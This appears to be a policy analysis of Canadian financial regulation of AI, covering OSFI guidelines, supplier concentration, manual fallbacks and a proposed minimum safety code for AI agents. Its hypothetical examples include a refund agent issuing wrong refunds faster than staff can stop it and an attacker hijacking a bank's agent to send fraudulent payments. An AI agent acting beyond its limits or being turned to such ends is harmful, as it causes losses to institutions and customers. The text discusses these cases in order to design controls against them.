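The best-known example of correlated failure, which did not involve AI, occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. FIFAI II's final report, which OSFI published, cites an estimate that this cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The report also mentions a more recent outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and says such events revealed a gap between "plans on paper and practical readiness".

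AI could make a similar accident more likely. The Bank of Canada's *Financial Stability Report 2026* (2026) expects AI-assisted attacks to force more frequent and hurried software updates, and says institutions' reliance on shared systems and suppliers amplifies the risk. A supplier with less time to test an update is more likely to send out a faulty one, and all its customers may install it on the same day.

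### What B-10 and E-21 expect

OSFI links its practices on suppliers to three of B-10's six outcomes. Under these, an institution identifies and assesses the risks its suppliers pose (outcome 2), keeps those risks within its risk appetite (outcome 3), and monitors suppliers' performance and deals with incidents (outcome 4). B-10 took effect on May 1, 2024, according to OSFI's consultation summary, *Third-party Risk Management guideline* (2023). For high-risk or critical suppliers, institutions should have a written exit plan that sets out what would trigger an exit, how to leave in an emergency or in an orderly way, and which alternatives exist, with their costs and timelines.

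B-10 starts from the supplier, while OSFI's *Operational Risk Management and Resilience*, or E-21, starts from the service that customers need. Its three outcomes are that risk management supports resilience, that operational risks stay within approved limits, and that critical operations continue through disruptions. An operation is critical if its disruption would endanger the institution or harm others that depend on it. For each one, the institution should:

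- map the people, technology, information, facilities and suppliers it relies on;
- set a "tolerance for disruption", the most disruption it could withstand, measured for example in hours offline or customers affected;
- test whether it could stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, such as the loss of a critical supplier.

OSFI published Guideline E-21, *Operational Risk Management and Resilience*, in August 2024 and phased it in. In the covering letter, OSFI said it expected institutions to meet the section on business continuity, disaster recovery and related subjects by September 1, 2025, and the whole guideline by September 1, 2026. Institutions have until September 1, 2027 to finish testing all their critical operations. OSFI's suggestion to map AI dependencies came only seven weeks before institutions were due to finish their maps. A bank that had left AI out may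 have had to reopen a nearly finished map, but it still has time to include AI failures in its tests.

| Practice in the July bulletin | Closest existing expectation | What the bulletin adds |
|---|---|---|
| Map AI dependencies to critical operations | E-21, Principle 6 | AI by name |
| Test AI outages and set up manual fallbacks | E-21, Principle 8; B-10, Principle 9 | AI failures as a scenario |
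| Assess portability and substitutability, and report material concentration to boards | B-10 on criticality and concentration; E-21 on reporting | AI services by name, and concentration as a subject for the board |
| Manage suppliers' AI risks within the existing programme | B-10 generally | Little |
| Require suppliers to disclose their use of AI | B-10 on subcontractors, in part | A duty to disclose AI use itself |

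The bulletin does not cite outcomes 5 and 6 of OSFI's Guideline B-10, although both contain useful advice on AI suppliers. Outcome 5 covers contracts that an institution cannot negotiate, which are common with large technology companies. Outcome 6 covers moving between cloud services.

Suppose a home insurer uses an AI agent to read each claim, check it against the policy and draft a decision. Paying claims is very likely a critical operation, so the insurer's map of what that operation depends on should include the agent, the company that supplies its model, the cloud service, the policy database and the employees who handle difficult cases. The map can also show whether the insurer's backup, a second company's software that reads claims, relies on the same model. If it does, the backup will be useless when that model goes offline.

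Under B-10, institutions should also look for geographic concentration. Two suppliers with data centres on the same power grid could fail together in a long blackout. Collins notes that backup generators can run a data centre for hours but not for days or weeks.

The board needs only a short version of the map. The insurer's directors could be told that three of the company's five critical operations would stop if one supplier failed, and that switching would take six weeks. They could then decide whether to pay for a backup. Knowing only that the company uses 14 AI suppliers would not help them much with that decision.

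### Can one model replace another?

Portability is the ability to move data and applications to another supplier at an acceptable cost, while substitutability is the ability of that supplier's product to do the job. The insurer might connect a new model to its agent in an afternoon, then find that the model assesses water damage claims incorrectly.

Replacing the model is difficult because the insurer has adapted the agent to it. Employees may have added "be strict about missing receipts" to the prompt because the old model approved claims too readily, and the same instruction could make a stricter model reject valid claims. A new model may also use the agent's tools differently.

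If the insurer's employees added a test whenever the old model made a mistake, the tests cover that model's weaknesses. A new model could pass them all and still fail on claims the old one always got right. The insurer should therefore also try the new model on a random sample of recent claims that experienced employees have decided.

There is little direct evidence on how well such replacements work in finance. The FSB found few signs that authorities were assessing in depth how easily AI services could be replaced, and suggested that authorities collect estimates of how much switching would cost and how long it would take. In the coding results described earlier, one Claude model did much better in one tool than in another, which suggests that performance depends a good deal on how well a model fits the software around it.

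At this volume, replacing a model that gets 97 percent of claims right with one that gets 92 percent right would raise the number of wrong drafts from 18 a day to 48. The insurer could probably accept that for a week if employees checked every large payment or refusal, but not for a year.

The insurer can therefore probably replace one model with another, but not quickly unless it has prepared. It should keep its prompts, documents and test cases in its own systems and run the tests on a second model every few months. It should also have the second model reviewed and approved in advance, because Guideline E-23 will apply to the insurer from May 2027 and starting a review during an outage would delay the switch.

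The insurer could also use an open-weight model running on its own computers as a backup. The FSB notes that such models can reduce dependence on particular suppliers, while closed models may tie users to the vendor's infrastructure. Small models need much less computing power, and one that can only sort claims by urgency would still be useful in an emergency. But the insurer would need people who can maintain the model, and many small firms have no such staff.

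### Can employees still do the work by hand?

Before the insurer started using its AI agent, 12 employees each decided 50 claims a day. Two years later, three of them remain and handle only the difficult cases. If the agent fails and each of them can now decide 40 claims a day, they will decide 120 of the 600 that arrive daily, and the backlog will grow by 480 a day. If the insurer can tolerate a backlog of 2,400 claims, it will reach that limit in five days.

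The plan works much better if the three employees decide urgent claims first instead of trying to do all of the agent's work. If 60 of each day's claims are urgent, such as those from families whose homes have no heating, the employees can decide all of them and 60 others. The insurer needs a quick way to identify urgent claims without the agent, which could be a question on the claim form.

The insurer may have removed employees' permission to approve ordinary claims, or the screen they used to do it, which could be a bigger obstacle than lack of practice. Newer employees may never have decided a claim without the agent's draft. A discussion could easily miss these problems, but switching off the agent for a day would quickly reveal them. E-21 allows discussions, simulations and tests on live systems, depending on how critical an operation is. A live test seems worth the inconvenience for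 any operation an institution calls critical.

Participants in the October workshop warned that over-reliance on AI tools could cause employees to lose skills, but OSFI reports no measurements of this. Respondents to the Bank of Canada's survey said that AI let them move employees to higher-value work, one of its main benefits, but an institution that does this has fewer people to call on in an outage.

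The insurer could keep its employees in practice by having them decide 5 percent of ordinary claims without the agent. That is 30 claims a day, which would take three-quarters of one person's time. This is a lot of work for a team of three, but the insurer would also learn how often the agent and experienced employees disagree.

Some work has no manual fallback. For example, people cannot check card payments for fraud in the fraction of a second that a shop's terminal allows, so a bank's best fallback is simpler software, such as fixed rules that block unusually large foreign purchases. This software would miss more fraud and annoy more customers than the AI system, but most payments would still go through.

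### Suppliers that use AI without saying so

An institution may depend on AI that it never bought. Suppose an insurer pays a company to estimate repair costs from photographs, and a model now does most of the estimating that the company's employees used to do. The insurer still gets an estimate for each claim, so it has no reason to add the model to its map of dependencies.

OSFI suggests that institutions require their suppliers to disclose whether and how they use AI to deliver services. This goes further than B-10, whose list of events that important suppliers should have to report includes security incidents, changes of ownership and significant operational changes, but not use of AI. B-10 does say that suppliers should report subcontracting, which might cover a supplier that rents its model from another company, but probably not one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

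An institution can enforce such an obligation only if it is in the contract, so it may have to wait for renewal. Nearly every supplier now uses AI somewhere, and if suppliers had to report all of it, the insurer would receive many notices about minor uses such as email software. The insurer would do better to ask which of the services it buys rely on AI, which model and cloud provider they use, whether its data reaches either one, and what happens if either fails. The supplier should have to update its answers before any major change.

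According to OSFI, FIFAI II's final report says that even Canada's largest institutions "may have limited leverage" over some suppliers' contract terms and transparency. A small repair estimator that wants to keep a large customer will probably agree to that customer's terms, but a global cloud company may not. Smaller institutions have even less leverage and often rely more on outside suppliers.

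Under B-10, OSFI expects an institution that has to accept a supplier's standard contract to still manage the risk, for instance through backups and workarounds, and to formally accept the remaining risk where applicable. The guideline also permits pooled audits, in which several institutions examine a supplier together. A supplier would find it harder to refuse a group of institutions than a single one, and it has to answer their shared questions only once.

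### What one institution cannot control

During the consultation on B-10, institutions told OSFI that any one of them would find it hard to assess concentration risk. OSFI replied that they should assess systemic concentration "to the greatest extent possible". An institution may only be able to do this to a limited extent, because it knows its own suppliers but not its competitors'.

OSFI is better placed to find out which AI companies support critical operations at several large banks. Institutions have to give it information about their suppliers on request, and most should by now have the maps that E-21 calls for. OSFI could combine these across institutions, as the FSB recommends authorities do. Workshop participants suggested that supervisors use AI to track such dependencies in real time.

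Knowing about the concentration would not remove it, because each bank may have good reasons for its choice. Suppose the most popular supplier fails on one day in 1,000, while its smaller rivals each fail on one day in 100. A bank that chooses the popular supplier then has 90 percent fewer outages than it would with a rival. But if all five banks choose it, they all fail together on one day in 1,000, rather than the one day in ten billion expected if each used a different rival and the rivals failed independently. A bank that chose a smaller supplier to avoid this would have more outages, while much of the benefit would go to other banks' customers.

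Backup plans can also conflict. If all five banks plan to switch to the same second supplier, it may not have enough computing capacity for all of them at once, so each bank's plan could pass its own test and still fail in a real outage. FIFAI II's final report recommends tests that assume several providers fail together, which would expose part of this problem. A joint exercise that included the suppliers would be better, but OSFI expects institutions to involve critical suppliers in their tests only on a "best-effort basis".

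International guidance has the same limit. The sound practice on suppliers that the FSB (2026) proposed in June covers "supply chain and concentration risks and business continuity", according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. The practice is meant for financial institutions, which can manage their own exposure but not the whole market's.

Participants in the October workshop did not think that forcing institutions to diversify would be a simple solution, because there are few suppliers and switching is hard. They generally agreed that institutions should choose their own suppliers. OSFI and its co-hosts asked them to pick up to two actions that would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks. Legislation on AI service providers was chosen by 52 percent, common testing and certification by 44 percent, more disclosure by 33 percent,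 and moving AI models to alternative suppliers by 27 percent. Many participants worked for financial institutions, which would benefit if the law placed more of the burden on suppliers. But they were right that most of these suppliers are outside financial regulation, and OSFI's bulletin cannot change that.

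## Whether financial institutions need rules written for AI

The July bulletin is based on the view that OSFI's existing guidelines already cover AI, so institutions need help applying them more than they need new rules. In October 2026, Superintendent Peter Routledge said OSFI was considering an AI "safety code" with minimum standards, which suggests he no longer thinks that help is enough. The existing guidelines cover nearly everything that can go wrong with AI inside one institution, but they let each institution decide how fast and how strong its controls must be, and one that decides badly can harm others. A few minimum standards for AI agents would therefore be useful, but a long general code would probably add little.

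### The argument for technology-neutral guidelines

A technology-neutral rule describes what an institution should achieve, whatever tools it uses. In 2024, OSFI and FCAC applied the term to consumer protection rules and to their existing guidance on model risk, suppliers, cyber security and operational resilience. The argument behind the July bulletin also depends on the idea that AI's risks are versions of risks institutions already manage. A wrong income figure is a model risk, a hijacked agent is a cyber risk, and a supplier's outage is a third-party risk. If the existing rules are technology-neutral and AI's risks are familiar ones, an institution that applies the guidelines properly to its AI has done enough.

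There are good reasons to keep rules technology-neutral. If OSFI had once required a manager to sign every change to a mortgage file, it would have needed a new rule when the files went online and another when agents began to edit them. A rule that banks must be able to trace every change would have worked throughout. Neutral rules also avoid arguments over labels, such as whether a script that calls a language model once a day is an "agent". In the United States, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, makes a similar case in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*.

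OSFI has already made a partial exception in Guideline E-23, which addresses AI and machine learning by name. BLG describes the guideline as part of an effort to fill Canada's legislative gap on AI. But naming the technology did not make E-23 much more precise. OSFI tells owners of autonomous models to consider "alternative controls" without listing any, so a bank with an AI agent still has to work out what they should be.

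The July bulletin gives a reason to doubt the argument. OSFI wrote that AI was "challenging existing risk management frameworks" and the effectiveness of existing controls, yet it tied nearly every practice to a guideline already in force. Both can be true if the frameworks under strain are the institutions' own rather than OSFI's guidelines. For example, tracing every change to a file can remain a sound goal after an institution's old method of doing it stops working. Whether neutral guidelines are enough then depends on whether institutions notice such failures in time and find better methods.

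### Agents that act faster than people can respond

Suppose a bank uses an agent to refund disputed card charges. A large shop changes the name that appears on customers' statements, and the agent starts to treat genuine purchases as fraud. It issues three refunds a second, averaging $80 each. An alarm goes off at once, but an employee needs ten minutes to find the cause and stop the agent. By then it has made 1,800 wrong refunds worth $144,000. A clerk making the same mistake, and issuing one refund every five minutes, would have issued two in that time, worth $160.

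The second premise holds up fairly well here. Banks have always made wrong payments and have long used limits, alarms and reversals to deal with them. But an agent can do more damage before anyone can respond, so a ten-minute response that would be excellent for the clerk's mistake is poor for the agent's.

B-13 covers the refund agent but lets the bank decide how quickly it must be able to stop the agent. A careful bank would conclude that no employee is fast enough and have ordinary software halt the agent after 50 refunds in a minute, which would limit the loss to about $4,000. A less careful bank might keep its ten-minute procedure and believe that it complied. OSFI's supervisors could disagree, but they might not look at the agent until after the loss. OSFI has recognised the general problem and, in its bulletin on frontier AI, recommended controls "supported by automation" so that institutions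 could handle AI-enabled threats faster.

Customers' AI agents are a harder case. Suppose a bank holds $10 billion in online savings, and a fifth of that money belongs to people whose agents move it whenever another bank offers a better rate. If a competitor raises its rate at noon, $2 billion could leave by evening, as far as payment limits allow. None of the bank's systems has failed, so B-13 is of little help. The relevant rules are OSFI's liquidity requirements, which require banks to prepare for 30 days of stress. A bank could hold enough liquid assets to cover a month of withdrawals and still struggle to turn them into cash in an afternoon.

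Losing deposits is one of the oldest risks in banking, and the liquidity rules don't mention technology. However, they include an assumption about time that regulators chose when people moved their own savings. OSFI could revise such assumptions without writing rules about AI, but someone first has to find them in the existing rules.

### Failures that spread between institutions

OSFI wrote in July that AI failures can "create correlated impacts across institutions", but its guidelines tell each institution how to manage its own risks. This may not protect the whole system, because institutions rely on a small number of suppliers and many of their AI systems may make the same choice at the same time. The Global Risk Institute, which hosted the October 2025 workshop on financial stability with OSFI and others, reported that participants agreed AI could "drive correlated market behaviour"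 and amplify credit risk.

For example, five banks might use lending models trained on similar data. When restaurant sales fall, all five models recommend cutting credit to restaurants in the same week. Each model could pass review under E-23, and each bank's caution would be reasonable if the others kept lending. But when all five banks cut credit at once, sound restaurants cannot refinance, some default, and the banks lose money they would otherwise have recovered.

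New AI rules for individual banks would not necessarily prevent this, because the weakness comes from supervising institutions one by one. Requiring every model to be accurate would not help, since the models may all be accurate about the risk to one lender. OSFI would have to compare the banks' models and test how they behave together.

An institution with weak controls can also harm others directly. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent at a small trust company and has it send thousands of fraudulent but correctly formatted payments to larger banks. The banks must either absorb some of the losses or stop accepting the company's payments, which would also hurt its honest customers. If better controls would cost the trust company $300,000 a year, save it $200,000 in expected losses and save other banks $500,000, they would be worth having. But the trust company would lose $100,000 a year by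 paying for them, so it has a financial reason not to.

Neither a suggestion nor better guidance on applying B-13 changes that calculation. This is the best argument for a binding minimum, and Routledge made a similar one in October.

### How Routledge's position changed

In late 2025, Routledge told a Thomson Reuters conference that trying to regulate AI then would probably mean "acting too early" and risk "doing more harm than good". Urosevic's *OSFI not thinking of touching AI regulation for now* reports the remarks without giving their date. Routledge also discussed the federal budget's plans for stablecoins and a financial crimes agency, which places the conference soon after the November 2025 budget.

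He acknowledged that by standing back, OSFI accepted that institutions might use AI in ways that led to "unintended and unwanted risk concentrations". In return, institutions would have room to experiment. He thought boards and executives should work out how to use AI responsibly, and added that "we don't want to interfere".

OSFI had been stricter with itself. When public AI tools became widely available, it cut off its employees' access to all of them to protect confidential information, a step Routledge called "painful, but necessary". OSFI then acquired internal models and began a programme of experiments that he called "pretty bold". One agency's experience is limited evidence about banks, but it suggests that a firm rule about data need not end experimentation.

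On October 7, 2026, Routledge told the Global Risk Institute's summit in Toronto that OSFI was considering minimum standards for how banks use AI. Chouiekh described this as a shift from a largely hands-off approach. Routledge's reasons were that criminals could use Claude Mythos and other frontier models, and that autonomous agents work with little human oversight. "That's frightening," he told reporters. He thought Canadian banks were generally prepared, though some were ahead of others. He wanted a "minimum level of safety or resilience" so that one institution's weakness would be less likely to spread.

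His two positions conflict less than they may seem to, because in 2025 he had objected mainly to the timing, and the models had become much more capable by October 2026. But his newer argument about weak institutions would have been just as sound in 2025. He had probably come to think that the harm one institution could do to others had grown enough to outweigh the burden of a rule.

OSFI had no draft of the code in October and no approved timeline, though Routledge said a consultation could begin as early as spring. He expected the code to go further than the bulletins and to build on the FIFAI forum and OSFI's work with the Financial Stability Board. The board had warned G20 banking leaders about frontier AI's cyber risks a month earlier, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

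It is also unclear how binding the code would be. OSFI could issue minimum standards as a guideline and enforce it through ratings and supervisory letters. If Ottawa put them in a regulation, a breach could lead directly to a fine. Routledge's phrase "minimum standards" fits either, but a guideline seems more likely because OSFI can issue one itself.

Institutions probably have a long wait for any safety code. OSFI published the final version of E-23 about 20 months before it takes effect. If OSFI began consulting on a safety code in spring 2027 and allowed a similar period, the code would not apply until at least 2029. OSFI could move faster, and it should do so for a few simple standards.

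### The October outlook and Routledge's later remarks

In April, OSFI's annual risk outlook listed AI among areas "where substantial work continues", outside its top risks. The Semi-Annual Risk Outlook, released in October the day after Routledge's speech, focused on how frontier AI can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026). OSFI told institutions to strengthen their governance, controls and testing.

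All four of those risks are familiar, so the outlook fits the technology-neutral argument better than a new code. Routledge also said in connection with the outlook that resilience is a competitive advantage, and that institutions that use AI responsibly will be well placed to thrive. This is probably true of a large bank that would lose customers after a public failure, but less true of the trust company in the example, where most of the benefit of good controls goes to others. If it were always true, OSFI would hardly need minimum standards, because every institution would want good controls out of self-interest.

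Less than a month later, on November 2, Routledge appeared to move in the opposite direction. He said that OSFI might have gone too far in protecting the financial sector and was raising its tolerance for risk. *Peter Routledge thinks Canada's financial system can handle more failure* (McIntyre, 2026) quotes him calling the system "tough enough to take a punch". He said that focusing only on stability would "draw our guardrails higher" until the industry stopped innovating. In June, OSFI had already lowered a capital buffer for the largest banks from 3.5 to 3 percent of risk-weighted assets, and in September Routledge had talked of easing capital requirements for smaller lenders.

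These remarks were about financial regulation in general and are compatible with a safety code. Routledge said the system could handle bank failures "provided they're rare and inexpansive". The failure of a lender that chose the wrong customers can meet that condition, since its shareholders take most of the loss and its competitors keep operating. A failure in which a hijacked agent sends fraudulent payments to other banks may not meet it. OSFI could, without contradiction, let more institutions fail from their own bad decisions while setting firmer limits on failures that spread.

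On December 8, OSFI (2026) published a new statement of its own risk appetite along similar lines. Financial resilience remains its primary objective, with competition and sustainable growth secondary. OSFI promised to treat new entrants in proportion to their size, complexity and potential impact, without "unnecessary prudential barriers". The announcement did not mention AI or the safety code, but requiring every small lender to adopt a long list of AI controls would be hard to reconcile with that promise, so OSFI has another reason to keep any code short.

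### How other regulators have chosen

Three other regulators have written documents specifically about AI, which differ in how binding they are. The OCC issued its framework for examiners on November 4, 2026. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Québec's Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF) published a draft guideline on the use of AI in July 2025. The table describes the Singapore and Québec documents as first proposed.

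| Document | Legal force | Scope | Treatment of agents | Risk tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSFI's July bulletin | Suggestions, linked to guidelines that institutions should follow | Technology, cyber and resilience risks of generative and agentic AI | A separate theme on access and autonomy | None |
| OCC's framework | A resource for examiners, with no expectations for banks | Mainly generative and agentic AI, including in credit decisions, privacy and compliance | Throughout, including outside agents that use a bank's channels | Illustrative tiers, based mainly on consequences |
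| MAS's proposed guidelines | Supervisory expectations; a breach is not an offence but can affect MAS's view of a firm | AI of all kinds, at all financial institutions | Included by name | A rating based on impact, complexity and reliance |
| AMF's draft guideline | Supervisory expectations | AI of all kinds at insurers, deposit-takers and trust companies, including fair treatment of customers | Mainly through general expectations for AI systems | A rating for every AI system |

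None of the four is a law with its own penalties, so a guideline like OSFI's safety code might be the firmest of them if it contained real minimums. The others mostly leave institutions or examiners to judge what is adequate. It is too early to tell which approach prevents more failures, and comparing them would be difficult because supervisors keep most of their findings confidential.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is about ordinary AI, despite its title. A recent executive order made the term the US government's name for AI in general, though it usually refers to a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. The OCC defines it as the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework may therefore apply to an AI mortgage agent at a Canadian bank with a US subsidiary.

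The framework has sixteen components and covers most of what is in OSFI's bulletin, but banks are not expected to use it even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Many surely will anyway. Morrison Foerster points out that the framework gives banks insight into what examiners may consider, and a bank that knows the likely questions has a good reason to prepare answers.

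OSFI did the reverse, advising institutions without publishing any instructions to its own supervisors. This makes it hard to check FundMore's prediction that examiners will turn the July practices into questions. OSFI could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing its supervisors' questions about AI agents, which would take far less time than writing a new code.

The OCC's framework is also more useful than the July bulletin in two ways. It suggests that a bank document what an agent is not designed to do and who may start it, as well as its permitted tools and data. And it mentions outside agents that reach a bank through its normal channels, such as a customer's agent that logs in to move savings. OSFI's practices for agents assume the institution controls the agent.

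Québec's draft shows how much a regulator's mandate affects its choice. The AMF supervises both how firms treat customers and whether they are sound, so it had to address bias in decisions and how firms explain them, which OSFI could leave to others. If the AMF's draft applied today, Desjardins would have to rate the risk of every AI system in its mortgage departments. Royal Bank, which offers the same products, would not have to under the July bulletin, though E-23 will require something similar for models from May.

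### Who wants minimum standards, and why

Routledge is the most prominent supporter of minimum standards in Canada, and his argument about weak institutions applies even if banks are careful. A well-run trust company could read the July bulletin and decide against some controls because they would cost it more than they save. Banks accept minimum capital rules for much the same reason, since each bank is safer if the others have to meet them too.

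Minimum standards could also help institutions negotiate with AI companies. A small insurer that asks a large AI company for fixed model versions, or for notice before an update, may be ignored. If every insurer in Canada had to ask for the same thing, the company would have more reason to agree. Small firms have the least bargaining power now, so this partly answers the worry that standards would hurt them.

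Other evidence shows that people in the industry see a gap, but it is less clear that they want binding rules to fill it. Respondents to a Global Risk Institute survey of Canada's financial sector said that technology was advancing faster than governance and regulatory frameworks, which could affect the whole sector. Mondaq reports that the FIFAI forum found its earlier EDGE principles still necessary but no longer sufficient. However, the forum's AGILE framework calls for supervision based on outcomes and for sandboxes, which let firms test new products under a regulator's supervision, according to Wealth Professional's *OSFI and Global Risk Institute release AGILE framework flagging AI risks*.

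### The case against

The most common objection to rules about AI is a serious one: they go out of date. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that AI models' cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would increase roughly 19-fold in the 20 months between E-23's publication and its start date. A code that OSFI drafted in 2023 would probably have covered employees pasting data into chatbots but barely mentioned agents. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly, which is easier because banks don't have to comply with it. Banks would find it much harder to follow a binding code that changed every few months.

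How quickly a standard ages depends on what it requires, though. A rule that agents' keys expire after 15 minutes could soon look arbitrary, while a rule that an institution must be able to stop any agent before it causes more than a set loss would apply equally well to a much faster agent.

A code would also burden small institutions more relative to their revenue. If it cost $500,000 a year to follow, a lender with $50 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of it on compliance. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could spend 100 times as much, because it has more AI systems, and still use only 0.1 percent. OSFI's December promise to avoid unnecessary barriers suggests it takes this concern seriously, and the OCC tells examiners to tailor their reviews to a bank's size and complexity. But exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake because they are the most likely to find that a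 control isn't worth its cost.

Routledge argued in 2025 that early rules could discourage useful experiments. According to the Global Risk Institute, several participants in the October 2025 workshop went further and said that failing to innovate quickly enough may be the greatest long-term risk. Many of them worked for firms that would have to follow any new rules, so they had an interest in the answer, but they could still be right. For example, a bank that delays an AI tool for finding software flaws leaves those flaws open for longer. But uncertainty about rules can also slow adoption, as it did while institutions waited for the final E-23. A short, clear standard might speed up some projects because boards would know what was enough.

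Harker's point that examiners already have suitable tools is perhaps the best objection to AI-specific rules in Canada. If OSFI finds a dangerous agent at a bank, it can demand a repair, lower the bank's rating or issue a direction without a new code. But OSFI must first find the agent, and it oversees more than 400 institutions. Routledge said OSFI has enough staff overall but needs more AI specialists, at a time when federal agencies are under pressure to limit hiring. A minimum standard would make institutions act before a specialist examines them, though OSFI would still need specialists to check that agents' limits work.

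### What a short code could require

The objections are much weaker against a short code than a long one. OSFI could limit the code to agents that can move money, change customers' records or alter live systems. For each such agent, an institution would have to:

- give it an identity that no person or other program shares;
- name someone who can stop it at any hour;
- set the largest loss it may cause before it stops automatically, and enforce that limit with software the agent cannot change;
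- test the stop and the limit regularly, and after every major change.

If the bank in the earlier example set a limit of $5,000 for its refund agent, the software would have to stop the agent after 62 refunds of $80. That would take about 20 seconds at three refunds a second, or about two seconds if the agent became ten times as fast, and the same standard would apply at either speed. For an agent that changes records, the limit could be a number of files. The standard would require nothing of an insurer that used AI only to draft letters, while a trust company with one payments agent would have to meet it for that agent. The requirement would depend on what an agent can do, which is also how the OCC suggests banks judge risk.

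This would still leave the problem of institutions sharing suppliers and using similar models. To address it, OSFI would have to compare institutions' dependencies itself, which would be easier if they all reported their AI models and cloud services in a common format.

OSFI could do any of this without waiting for the full safety code by issuing a regulatory notice, which does not require consultation when a risk appears quickly. A one-page notice on agents that can move money could take effect before the consultation begins, and OSFI would learn what belongs in the code from institutions' first attempts to comply.
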